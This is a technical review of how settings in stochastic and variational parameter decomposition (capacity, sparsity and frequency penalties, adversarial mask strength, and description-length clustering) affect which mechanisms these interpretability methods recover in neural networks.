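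In the per-layer transcoders, 57.0 per cent of the units in the 4,000-unit dictionary had more than one match in the 32,000-unit dictionary. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents did. The pattern is reportedly similar for any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7.

The transcoder figure is good evidence of splitting. The VPD figure is much harder to interpret, because a subcomponent with no match at all can't have two. In the seed comparison, the average best match between write vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48, just below the cutoff, even though those runs had the same capacity. Runs with different capacities are unlikely to agree better, because they start from different vectors and so also differ in everything that a new seed would change. Bushnaq and colleagues note that VPD's similarity across capacities is low.

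Comparing how often the two methods split components requires knowing how many subcomponents have any match. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the transcoder units have at least one match. Then 63 per cent of the matched units have several. For VPD, the figure of 2.7 per cent is compatible with very different rates. If only 5 per cent of the subcomponents have a match, 54 per cent of those have several, and the two methods split at almost the same rate. If 60 per cent have a match, fewer than 5 per cent of those have several, and VPD is clearly better.

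The cutoff can also make the test miss a piece that has split into many dissimilar parts. The squared cosines between a vector and a set of directions at right angles to each other add up to at most 1. A piece that splits equally into two such directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and both count as matches. If it splits equally into four, each cosine is exactly 0.5 and none of them counts.

Comparing only the write vectors can also indicate splits where there are none. Two subcomponents may write the same thing in response to quite different inputs, for example when two unrelated contexts both make a closing bracket likely. They would then be mistaken for two halves of one piece.

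Researchers could improve the test by reporting the share of subcomponents with exactly one match, and by running the same comparison on the five existing runs with different seeds but equal capacity. If about 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in those runs also have several matches, extra capacity doesn't raise that share, but if far fewer do, some subcomponents are splitting. Researchers could also look for near-duplicates within each run, which doesn't require two runs to agree. If a broad subcomponent splits into narrow ones that do similar jobs, the largest run should contain more pairs with similar vectors than the smallest.

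Until someone does this, the capacity sweep is stronger evidence than the matching test. It shows that VPD doesn't use all the components it is allowed, but not that a run allowed more components finds the same ones.

### Choosing the capacity

Because the number of subcomponents in use stays flat as the capacity grows, VPD users can choose the capacity with less care than most other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with too many subcomponents and then looking at the spectrum of mean causal importances after an exploratory run. The spectrum shows each subcomponent's importance averaged over a batch, sorted and on a log scale. It usually drops sharply between the subcomponents in use and the rest. If the means fall gradually to about one in a thousand and then drop to one in a billion, any threshold in the gap gives the same count.

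They find this more reliable than counting how often each subcomponent is active. Many subcomponents occasionally have tiny, meaningless importances, so the count depends heavily on the threshold for calling a subcomponent active. This is presumably also why the two published counts differ so much.

In their experience, training works best when the capacity is about twice the true number of subcomponents. That number isn't known in advance, so one runs the method, reads the number off the spectrum and adjusts the capacity for the next run.

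Their own main run doesn't follow this advice very closely. Its capacity was nearly four times the number of live subcomponents, and the excess varied a lot between layers:

| Layer | Available | Alive (mean importance above one in a million) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 2.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 11.5 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 2.8 |

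Each layer had 3,072 and 3,584 subcomponents for its two MLP matrices, 1,024 each for its attention value and output matrices, and 512 each for its query and key matrices. The second layer's query matrix used 15 of its 512, less than a thirtieth.

Since the run at four times this capacity had about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality, exceeding the factor of two seems to have done little harm on this model. It does use more memory, and the read and write vectors of the largest run contain nearly 500 million numbers, almost all in subcomponents that the network never needs. It would make sense to choose the capacity separately for each matrix after an exploratory run, and to repeat the run with a different capacity before relying on any particular piece.

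## How the sparsity and robustness settings change the components

The exact capacity matters little in VPD, but other settings need careful tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings to adjust for each new model. The importance-minimality coefficient and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversarial masks usually take the most work. The other three are the frequency-minimality coefficient, the capacity and the coefficient of the Delta penalty.

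Tuning the sparsity and robustness settings threatens identifiability if several values give decompositions that look equally good but contain different components. There is no such problem if the wrong values give visibly bad decompositions and the good values all give the same one.

A high coefficient on the Delta penalty probably doesn't harm the components. The advice is to raise it by factors of ten until the sum of the subcomponents performs like the target model, and going well past that point is safe. The main run used a coefficient of 10 million, so the penalty makes up about 24 of the final training loss of 24.62. A difference in total loss between two runs would therefore mostly reflect how exactly the subcomponents add up to the weights. Comparing the other loss terms separately would be a better way to find out whether one run got stuck.

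### The importance-minimality coefficient

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tried several values of this coefficient on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They switched on one input feature at a time, at a value of 0.75, and recorded the causal importance of every subcomponent.

At a suitable value of the coefficient, each piece of the input matrix was important for exactly one feature, and the output matrix had 50 pieces that were active together and made up its rank-50 component. When the coefficient was too low, several pieces of the input matrix were important for the same feature. When it was too high, the output matrix split into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature, although many also had small importances for other features. Importances that should have been 1 also fell far below 1, and the reconstruction losses rose.

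The failure at low values is probably a training problem. In the ideal case any coefficient above zero favors the same decomposition, but a very small one pushes gradient descent toward it only weakly. The failure at high values is more worrying, because APD also produced 100 output pieces and the count alone doesn't show that it is wrong. The run also had only 100 subcomponents available for the matrix, so it may have stopped at 100 because it ran out.

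The falling importances are easier to explain. Suppose that removing a needed piece completely would cause a squared error of $a$. If its mask is a random number between its importance $g$ and 1, the average error is $a(1-g)^2/3$. With a sparsity coefficient of $\beta$, the loss for this piece is

$$\frac{a(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g^p.$$

The toy network's decomposition used $p = 2$, for which the best importance is

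$$g = \frac{1}{1 + 3\beta/a}.$$

A coefficient one fiftieth the size of $a$ gives an importance of 0.94, and a coefficient half the size of $a$ gives 0.40. The importance shrinks, but the piece stays the same size. At 0.94, the masks can remove up to 6 per cent of the piece, which does little harm, but at 0.40 they can remove more than half.

The SPD paper recommends checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs, and lowering the coefficient if they don't.

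### Negative masks

The VPD paper later traced most of the splitting at high coefficients to a detail of the code. The network that predicts causal importance outputs an unrestricted number for each piece, which a function called a hard sigmoid then clamps to between 0 and 1. The function is flat below 0, so it passes back no gradient there, and a piece whose number falls below 0 can't recover even if it turns out to be necessary for the decomposed network's computation.

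SPD avoided this by giving the function a slope of 0.01 below 0. A raw output of −20 then became an importance of −0.2, and the mask could be anything from −0.2 to 1. SPD's developers thought negative masks were acceptable because a piece with no effect on the output should still have no effect when multiplied by a small negative number. The importance-minimality loss used a version of the function without this slope, so negative importances added nothing to this loss.

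Pieces labelled as unneeded often have some effect. A piece with importance $g$ has an average mask of $(1+g)/2$, which is 0.5 when $g$ is 0 and 0.4 when $g$ is −0.2. Training could adjust the contribution of unneeded pieces without being penalised, by pushing the raw outputs down. This may explain why the output matrix has so many pieces, though Bushnaq and colleagues report only that negative masks made training unstable.

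VPD replaces the slope with a straight-through gradient. In the forward pass, every raw output below 0 gives an importance of exactly 0. In the backward pass, the gradient for these outputs is reduced to a hundredth of its size, and it passes through only if it would raise the raw output. An inactive piece can therefore come back into use, and the reconstruction losses can't keep pushing its raw output down. The splitting largely disappeared with this change.

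The difference between 50 pieces at one coefficient and about 100 at another was mostly an artefact of the code, although it had looked like evidence against identifiability. Other cases of sensitivity to settings could have similar causes, so it would be premature to attribute them all to the objective. However, the correction is only a brief remark without a new sweep, so the range of coefficients that now gives 50 pieces is unknown. The calculation above also suggests that importances would still fall below 1 when the coefficient is high.

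### Lowering the exponent during training

The exponent $p$ in the importance-minimality loss determines what a high coefficient does to weak mechanisms. The table gives the importance that minimises the single-piece loss above:

| Coefficient divided by $a$ | Best importance, $p = 2$ | Best importance, $p = 1$ | Best importance, $p = 0.4$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
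| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

With an exponent of $p = 2$, every importance shrinks a little and none reaches zero. With $p = 0.4$, strong pieces keep an importance close to 1, while a piece drops out entirely if removing it causes an error less than about three times the coefficient. At a low exponent, the coefficient therefore sets how much a mechanism must matter to be included. Mechanisms close to this cutoff may appear in one decomposition and be missing from another with a slightly different coefficient, even if both runs are perfectly trained.

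The main VPD run is consistent with this. Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above 0 gave a cross-entropy of 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.5 gave 3.02, so most of the performance came from subcomponents with high importances.

A low exponent is a bad place to start, however. At an importance of 0.01, the slope of $g^p$ is 0.02 for $p = 2$ and 6.3 for $p = 0.4$. Early in training, when few pieces have a clear function, a slope that steep could push many of them to zero before they had learned anything useful. VPD therefore lowers the exponent in a straight line over the whole run:

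$$p(t) = 2 - 1.6\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}$$

In the main run, $p$ reached 1 after 250,000 of the 400,000 steps. The number of active subcomponents starts high and falls steadily, so the importance-minimality loss early in training predicts the final number better than the current count does. Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the coefficient rather than the schedule for $p$.

The schedule could matter for identifiability, because the components that form while the penalty is mild may determine which ones survive when it becomes strict, but there is little evidence either way. SPD used $p = 1$ for the smaller toy models of superposition and $p = 2$ for the larger ones. Its developers expected many other values to work, but they didn't compare values on the same network.

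Vigouroux and Sharkey used a different schedule for their two snippets of Python code. They stopped lowering $p$ at 1, raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.004 over the first fifth of training, then gradually reduced it to 0.001. The results from their two seeds agreed well, but both runs used the same schedule, so the agreement doesn't show that the schedule is unimportant.

### Choosing the coefficient

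In the SPD and VPD papers, the coefficients for importance minimality range from 0.000005 for the three-layer toy network to 0.003 for the smallest one, with 0.0002 for the language model. These values aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ in their outputs, the size of their errors and the number of pieces they use. Nobody has a formula that gives the right value for a new network.

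The SPD paper suggests some ways to narrow the choice of settings, including requiring the decomposed network to perform almost as well as the original. The main VPD run falls short of this standard, because random masks raised its cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the target model had reached after 27 per cent of its training compute. A lower sparsity coefficient would probably reduce the gap, but more subcomponents would be active at each position.

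Another suggestion is to choose the coefficient using mechanisms that are already known. In a language model's embedding, for example, each token should have its own mechanism. A researcher could also insert an identity matrix into the model and choose a coefficient for which the decomposition recovers it as a single high-rank component. I find this the most attractive option, because it would base the coefficient on something other than the researcher's taste. The main VPD run can't provide the embedding check, because it didn't decompose the embedding. A coefficient that is right for an identity matrix might also be wrong for weaker mechanisms elsewhere in the model.

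It may be possible to avoid choosing a single value. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training the importance network to predict the level of detail at which a description of the model would start to include each subcomponent. A short description would contain only the most important subcomponents, and a longer one would add weaker subcomponents until it recovered the model's full performance. Researchers who wanted different levels of detail could then use the same decomposition. This would make the choice of active subcomponents much less arbitrary, although all levels would still have to share one set of read and write vectors.

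### The frequency-minimality loss

The importance-minimality loss allows one piece to hold several unrelated functions, as long as the network never needs them at the same time. Two computations with the same write vector $u$ add up to another rank-one matrix, and so do two with the same read vector $v$:

$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top, \qquad u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)\,v^\top.$$

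Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example, known as ping-pong superposition, of a network with 64 circuits. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same origin neurons or exactly the same target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so the network needs one component per input whether the circuits are merged or separate.

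The frequency-minimality loss breaks the tie. Let $n_s = \sum_i (g_{i,s})^p$, which is roughly the number of positions in the batch at which subcomponent $s$ is important. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_s \log_2(1 + n_s),$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the batch. The table shows what happens when a piece that is important at 512 positions splits into equally common parts. The totals leave out the factor $1/N$:

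| Pieces | Positions each | Plain sparsity term | Frequency term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 4,609 |
| 2 | 256 | 512 | 4,099 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 3,083 |

Each halving reduces the penalty by about one unit per use of the piece, but the effect on the total loss is small. With the main run's batch of 32,768 positions and coefficient of 0.0001, splitting this piece in two lowers the loss by 1.6 millionths, and splitting it into eight lowers it by 4.7 millionths. The two reconstruction losses together contributed about 0.4 at the end of training. Some merged pieces could therefore easily remain in an otherwise well-trained run.

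#### Why a logarithm

Many formulas would separate merged circuits, because the penalty only has to grow slightly faster than the frequency. The argument for this formula is based on how precisely a component has to be written down.

With $b$ bits for each number, the rounding error is proportional to $2^{-b}$. Suppose that an error of size $\delta$ does damage proportional to $\delta^k$ each time the network uses the piece, and none when it doesn't. Over $n$ uses, the total damage is proportional to $n\,2^{-kb}$. To keep this below a fixed limit, the number of bits must be at least

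$$b = \frac{1}{k}\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

If $k = 2$, a piece that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit for each number. Each use adds the piece's description length to the total, so the total for a piece used $n$ times contains a term proportional to $n \log_2 n$.

The derivation assumes that rounding does the same damage to every piece on every input, which is unlikely. It supports the general shape of the penalty, but the researcher still has to choose how much weight to give it.

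#### How strong the penalty is

The suggested starting point is a frequency coefficient half as large as the importance-minimality coefficient. This makes the frequency loss sound like the weaker of the two, but the logarithm more than makes up the difference. In units of the importance-minimality coefficient, the combined cost of each use is

$$1 + \tfrac12\log_2(1+n).$$

This penalty is 1.5 for a piece the network uses once per batch, 5.5 for one it uses 512 times and 8.5 for one it uses at every position. The frequency loss makes up most of the penalty for any piece used more than three times per batch. It therefore makes sense to lower the importance-minimality coefficient when raising the frequency coefficient, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

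Under this formula, the batch size also affects sparsity. Doubling the batch doubles $n$, which adds about 1 to the logarithm for every common piece. With the main run's coefficients, this has the same effect on those pieces as raising the importance-minimality coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0003. Halving the batch to save memory therefore weakens the sparsity pressure, even if both coefficients stay the same.

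VPD's developers report that too low a frequency coefficient tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with a mixture of functions. They give no figures, but the formula predicts an effect in this direction. The number of live subcomponents stayed flat in the capacity sweep, but this was found at only one frequency coefficient. At another coefficient the number might be just as flat but higher or lower, and we couldn't tell from the sweep which of the two is the number of mechanisms in the model.

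### How strong an attack to train against

The third choice is how hard the optimiser should search for harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, giving the optimiser between 20 and 320 steps to find the masks that did the most damage:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the target model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
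| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, random masks gave about 0.24. A model that assigned the same probability to all 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked network was making confident predictions that were badly wrong. All of these masks were permitted, meaning they removed only what the decomposition had labelled as unneeded, so the labels are reliable against weak attacks but not strong ones.

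Part of this weakness is a defect, and VPD's developers expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust. But complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an optimiser with unlimited freedom can exploit interference from inactive circuits in superposition. To withstand this, a decomposition would have to label thousands of barely relevant circuits as needed on every input, so it would no longer be sparse. Requiring complete robustness would also exclude decompositions that most people would consider correct.

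#### Using the same masks on many texts

The evaluation limits this problem by making the optimiser choose a single $r$ for each subcomponent and use it throughout the batch. In the earlier example, 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, and an adversary could raise that output by about 50. If the signs vary at random from one position to the next and the optimiser has to use the same masks at all 65,536 positions of the test batch, it can raise the average output by at most about 0.16, because a circuit that raises the output at one position lowers it at another.

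A systematic flaw doesn't average out in this way. If two subcomponents cancel on every input, removing one of them does the same damage everywhere. Systematic flaws also matter more in practice. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will choose one set of subcomponents to remove and then run the model on many texts. That set is very unlikely to match the random interference on a particular text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that text.

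Training uses a looser rule that gives every position in the batch its own values of $r$. The optimiser then has about 1.3 billion numbers to adjust, but it makes only three small adjustments per training step. It could get stuck on masks that no longer do any harm, and the fresh attacks at evaluation are a check for this.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing it on the removals people would realistically want to perform and the texts they would run the edited model on. This is reasonable, but it makes the right decomposition depend partly on its intended use. A researcher who only wants to trace a few circuits and one who wants to delete large parts of a model could have good reasons to train against attacks of different strengths.

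#### Why this could change the components

Adversarial masks penalize interference much more than random masks do. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces contribute to an output, half of them 0.01 each and half −0.01 each, so that they cancel. Random masks cause a mean squared error of about 0.0008. The worst masks keep only the positive pieces, which shifts the output by 0.5 and gives a squared error of 0.25, about 300 times as much. With 1,000 such pieces the ratio is about 3,000, because the random error grows in proportion to the number of pieces and the worst-case error grows with the square of that number.

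If the objective included strong attacks, training would favor components that interfere less with each other, or more components would be labeled as necessary. Many small overlaps would be acceptable if the objective used only random masks. The two objectives could easily have different optima, even on the same network with the same sparsity coefficients.

VPD uses both kinds of mask, with equal coefficients. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating on the worst case at the expense of the average. The developers usually leave the balance between the two fixed by convention, and they don't report how other balances would change the components.

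One control run omitted the adversarial loss and kept everything else the same. The run with the adversarial loss had a much better cross-entropy when $r$ was small, meaning the masks removed most of each unneeded piece. This shows that the adversarial loss improves the decomposition by its own standard, but not whether the two runs found different components or labelled similar ones differently.

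Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiments suggest that the attacks don't have to run from the start of training. When they decomposed the four-layer model on two code snippets, they used the adversarial loss only for the last fifth of training and still got similar components from both seeds. On a 12-layer model, they switched it on after the first fifth. If the components had already formed before the attacks began, the attacks may have done more to refine them than to select them. Comparing the components just before and just after the switch would test this.

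### What the comparisons measured

Researchers have varied many of these settings, but they have seldom checked whether the components stayed the same:

| Setting | What researchers compared | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance-minimality coefficient | Several values on one toy network | Which pieces were important for which feature |
| Frequency-minimality coefficient | Values tried during development | No published figures |
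| Exponent $p$ | Different values on different toy networks | Recovery of the known mechanisms, without a comparison on the same network |
| Adversarial loss | On or off, one language-model run each | Cross-entropy |
| Capacity | Four values on the language model | Number of live pieces, sparsity, reconstruction, and multiple matches between write vectors |
| Random seed | Five seeds on the language model | Similarity of vectors, pieces and groups |

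Only the first row records how each component's function changes with a sparsity or robustness setting, and most of that change came from the negative masks. For language models, the published comparisons of these settings cover only losses and general advice. Bushnaq and colleagues mention extensive hyperparameter sweeps on other models, but report only that extra capacity didn't produce extra components.

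Cao and colleagues instead measured how good the components were. They tested the effect of VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the weights and be robust to removal, and found mixed results. They also tried counting a component as active only when its importance exceeded 0.01 or 0.1. A cutoff of 0.1 greatly improved how well an AI judge could recognise the components of the 67-million-parameter model, but scores on the two larger models stayed close to chance. These tests measure whether components make sense, but two quite different sets of components could get the same score.

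A sweep that measured whether the components stay the same would need a baseline, because two VPD runs differ considerably even when only the seed changes. Their rank-one pieces have an average best-match similarity of 0.283, so a similar score between runs with different coefficients would be little evidence of the coefficient's effect. One could train several seeds at each of three values, such as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0004, and compare the similarity between runs with the same value to the similarity between runs with different values. If the two were about equal, the coefficient would add no disagreement beyond what the seed already causes. Starting with the two-layer model trained on simple stories would take less compute than starting with the main language model, where every run processes 13 billion tokens.

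## How rank-one pieces are grouped into whole components

SPD and VPD produce rank-one pieces, but a mechanism can have a rank above one or span several matrices. Another step therefore has to group the pieces into components, and this step determines how big each component is. The grouping also matters when comparing decompositions, because a group can be identifiable even when its members are not.

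In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could find the groups by eye. For example, the output pieces of the 100-function network were important together whichever feature was active. For networks with unknown mechanisms, the SPD paper called for a clustering algorithm based on description length. The idea goes back to Braun and colleagues, who designed APD to look for the shortest description of a network's mechanisms.

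The VPD paper provides an algorithm for grouping subcomponents into components, but Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used it in their analysis of the language model because most individual subcomponents were already easy to interpret. One component it found responds to opening angle brackets and includes one value subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third. Another has four subcomponents and responds to opening angle brackets, curly brackets and quotation marks, and to the start of links. These could be two mechanisms or parts of one mechanism for opening delimiters. Whether the algorithm groups them into one component or two depends on how often their subcomponents are important together and on a setting called $\alpha$.

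### The cost of a grouping

The algorithm first rounds every causal importance to 0 or 1, with a default threshold of 0.01. A group counts as important at a position if at least one of its members does. The cost of a grouping is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is its rank, added up over the matrices it spans.

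The first term is for a reader who already has the full list of components and only needs to know which ones are important. Naming one of $k$ components takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The second term is for a reader who wants to understand a single input without the list. This reader needs the components themselves, which take longer to describe if their rank is higher. The researcher chooses $\alpha$ to set the weight of the second term.

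Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so that a name takes 13.3 bits. Two of the groups are single pieces. Each is important at 100 positions, and they share 50 of these. Kept apart, they cost

$$200 \times (13.3 + \alpha) = 2{,}658 + 200\alpha.$$

Merged, they form a rank-two group that is important at 150 positions, which costs

$$150 \times (13.3 + 2\alpha) = 1{,}993 + 300\alpha.$$

The totals use the unrounded logarithm. Merging saves 664 bits of names and adds $100\alpha$ bits for describing pieces where they aren't needed, so it shortens the total description if $\alpha$ is below 6.6. In general, merging saves one name at every position where both pieces are important and adds $\alpha$ bits at every position where only one is.

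Let $\text{co}$ be the chance that one piece is important given that the other one is. For two pieces that are equally common, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{\text{co}}{1-\text{co}} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

The paper's formula for the change in cost contains $s_{i,j}$, which Bushnaq and colleagues define as the number of positions where both groups are important. The rule above requires $s_{i,j}$ to count the positions where at least one group is important, because the merged group is important at all of those positions. An implementation that used the printed definition would treat pieces that are never important together as the best ones to merge.

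The algorithm also approximates the rank of a merged group by adding the two ranks. The true rank can be lower, for example when two pieces of a matrix share a write vector. The approximation probably helps, because with the true rank, merging such pieces would add nothing to the second term, and the clustering would rejoin the circuits that the frequency-minimality loss had separated.

### How $\alpha$ moves the boundary

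The table shows how large $\text{co}$ must be for a merge when there are 10,000 groups. The last column is for a piece that joins an equally common group of rank 49.

| $\alpha$ | Two single pieces | One piece and a group of 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

Two pieces that are important together half the time form one component at $\alpha = 1$ and two components at $\alpha = 10$, even though the network and the pieces are the same. Pieces that are always important together merge at any value of $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ matters only for pieces that are important together some of the time.

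Large groups are harder to join because the whole group must then be described at every position where only the new piece is important. The result can therefore depend on the order of the merges. A piece may qualify to join a single partner early on, but no longer qualify once that partner has joined a group.

The boundary depends much less on the number of pieces than on $\alpha$, because the number of pieces enters through a logarithm. With $\alpha = 10$, the boundary would be 0.60 for about 10,000 live subcomponents and 0.61 for about 7,000, the two counts published for the main run.

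$\alpha$ is better understood as a preference about how coarse the components should be than as the number of bits needed to write down a rank-one piece. Setting it to that number of bits would allow very few merges. The smallest pieces in the language model have 1,536 numbers, so even at one bit per number, $\alpha$ would be 1,536, and two pieces would merge only if they were important together more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ by working backwards from the value of $\text{co}$ at which two pieces should merge. They say that they didn't tune it carefully and that their components may not be the best grouping. Their description of the method doesn't give the value they used.

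#### Pieces that are important almost everywhere

Merging two pieces can lower the cost even when they overlap no more than chance would produce. In the language model's second layer, the query piece that directs attention to recent tokens is important at 96.7 per cent of positions, and a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines is important at 16 per cent. If the two were independent, both would be important at 15.5 per cent of positions and exactly one of them at 81.8 per cent. Merging them would still lower the cost for any $\alpha$ below about 2.5.

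Two pieces that are important nearly everywhere necessarily overlap heavily. The recent-token query piece works together with a key piece that is important at 99.8 per cent of positions, and the two would merge at any $\alpha$ below about 360. But the fourth layer also has a key piece that is important on almost every token, and it would probably end up in the same component whether or not it is related to them.

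Correlation would avoid this problem, because it is zero for independent pieces however common they are. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* links two SPD pieces according to the Pearson correlation of their importances, then uses spectral clustering to divide the resulting network where the links are weak. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters that span several layers and respond to text with a consistent linguistic function, such as marking tense. The paper treats these clusters as hypotheses to test causally later. The two methods could easily disagree about how to group pieces that are important almost everywhere.

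#### Pieces that are rarely important

Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, which slightly shortens all the remaining names, but the merge rule leaves out this saving. Over the whole text, it comes to about 1.44 times the average number of positions at which a group is important. This is negligible for common pieces, but for rare ones it can exceed everything else in the calculation.

Under the rule, two equally rare pieces that are never important together should never merge. Under the full cost, they merge if each is important less often than $0.72/\alpha$ times the average. In the main VPD run, the average live piece is important at about 2.1 per cent of positions, so at $\alpha = 1$ the cutoff is about 1.5 per cent. A few pieces that are important nearly everywhere raise the average, so a large share of pieces may be below this cutoff.

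In the 100-function network, each of the 100 input pieces is needed on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, and the output component is needed on 63 per cent. With these 101 components, merging two unrelated input pieces saves 0.024 bits per input and adds $0.020\alpha$. The clustering would therefore merge unrelated functions at any $\alpha$ below about 1.2, whereas the simple rule puts this limit at about 0.03. Higher values can still give the correct grouping, but someone who relied on the rule alone could choose an $\alpha$ that is far too low.

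### Merging at random

The algorithm begins with every piece in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step, it ranks all possible merges by their effect on the objective it is minimising, lowest first, and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$, where $J$ is the merge's rank, counting from zero. It picks the top-ranked merge 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five 63 per cent of the time. The choice is random because no later step can undo a merge, so always taking the top-ranked one could lead to a poor grouping.

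With 10,000 pieces there are about 50 million pairs at the start, so the first few dozen candidates are probably almost equally good and the choice among them hardly matters. It matters more towards the end, when some candidates lower the objective and others raise it.

The algorithm merges groups until only one remains, then returns the groups from the step at which a further merge stopped lowering the cost. Because the merges are random, the change in cost can rise above zero, fall below it and rise again, so there may be more than one such step.

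Two runs of the clustering algorithm on the same pieces can return different components, so clustering adds variation that doesn't come from the decomposition. This could partly explain the low seed similarity of grouped components (0.318), but no one seems to have measured how much. Checking would take little compute, because one could cluster a single decomposition several times without training anything.

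### Links that the counts miss

The algorithm counts pieces as important together only if they are important at the same position in the text. Attention moves information between positions, so pieces of one mechanism are often important at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an induction head, an attention mechanism that continues a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence. Its query and key pieces might never be important at the same position.

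Their analysis of the second layer includes a similar case. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and related verbs such as "seems". It is typically important only if a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, because it then attends to a key piece that responds to that word. In "it is", the key piece is important at "it" and the query piece at "is". The two pieces detect the phrase together, but the number of positions where both are important could be close to zero. An algorithm that also compared each position with earlier ones could find such pairs, but it would have to rule out many more chance overlaps.

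Clustering after training causes another problem. During training, every unneeded piece has its own mask, so one piece of a future component can be at full strength while the other is at zero. VPD therefore has to label two pieces "needed" even if they cancel each other out, since they stop cancelling when their masks differ. If they belonged to one component from the start, they would share a mask and always cancel, so the component would be unneeded.

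The losses are therefore stricter than a decomposition into whole components requires. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this does much harm in practice. They suggest that a future method could cluster the pieces during training and adjust the masks accordingly. Such a method might find shorter descriptions, but $\alpha$ would then affect the pieces as well as their grouping.

### Tests against known groups

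*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated report by Mayner on Goodfire's sharing site, provides the most direct test. Mayner kept 20 published decompositions fixed and changed only the measure of how closely two pieces belong together. The decompositions were of the toy networks that compute many functions on few neurons. Fifteen came from SPD, for networks with one, two or three layers. The other five came from what Mayner calls "variational" parameter decomposition, apparently VPD, for a two-layer network.

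Mayner derived the correct groups from the networks' weights. In the deeper networks, input pieces in different layers count as one mechanism if they serve the same feature. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings match, across all pairs of pieces, on whether the pair belongs together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Measure of how closely two pieces belong together | Average score |
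| --- | --- |
| Joint importance, without rounding | 0.992 |
| Joint importance, rounded at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Joint importance, rounded at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC, which uses gradients and activations | 0.248 |
| Fisher, which compares effects on the output through gradients | −0.012 |

Mayner had predicted that the Fisher measure would win, but it did no better than chance. This makes the result for joint importance more convincing, since the experiment wasn't set up to favor it. The score without rounding was above 0.97 in all four types of network.

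VPD's default threshold of 0.01 did worst of the three versions of joint importance. Rounding at 0.01 treats an importance of 0.02 the same as one of 1, even though many tiny importances mean nothing. However, the 95 per cent interval for the default's shortfall against the unrounded version runs from 0 to 0.68, which suggests that the problem affects some networks much more than others. Raising the threshold to 0.1, or not rounding, still looks like an easy improvement.

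These scores don't test $\alpha$ or VPD's stopping rule, because Mayner gave every method the correct number of groups, which is the hardest thing to determine for a new network. The toy networks are also unusually easy to cluster. Each feature occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, so pieces of the same mechanism almost always appear together and pieces of different mechanisms almost never do. A wide range of $\alpha$ would therefore give the same groups. A test of the choice of $\alpha$ would need known mechanisms that overlap perhaps a third or half of the time, and the algorithm would have to determine when to stop without being given the number of groups.

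Joint importance also fails when the learned importances carry no information about the grouping. Mayner built 27 artificial decompositions of this kind with known groups, and joint importance scored about zero on them, while Fisher scored 0.36 and K-FAC 0.31. In another constructed test, where independent inputs triggered pieces with the same effect on the output, joint importance did much better than Fisher. The two measures reflect different ideas of which pieces belong together, and neither is right for every network.

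For the 67-million-parameter language model there are no known groups, so Mayner measured how well the model's predictions were preserved when only some of the groups stayed active. Mayner tried six numbers of groups, from 128 to 4,096, but the two smallest gave no valid comparison. Of the other four, 1,024 groups damaged the predictions least on average across three clustering methods. Joint importance without rounding then beat the gradient-based measures on held-out text. Choosing the number of groups by their effect on predictions is an attractive alternative to choosing $\alpha$ subjectively, although a different test of the predictions might favor a different number.

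In tests on closing brackets and possessive pronouns, the groups based on joint importance also mattered more than those based on gradient measures. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", activating only the selected joint-importance groups restored 99.9 per cent of the lost log-probability of "her", while the gradient-based groups restored almost none.

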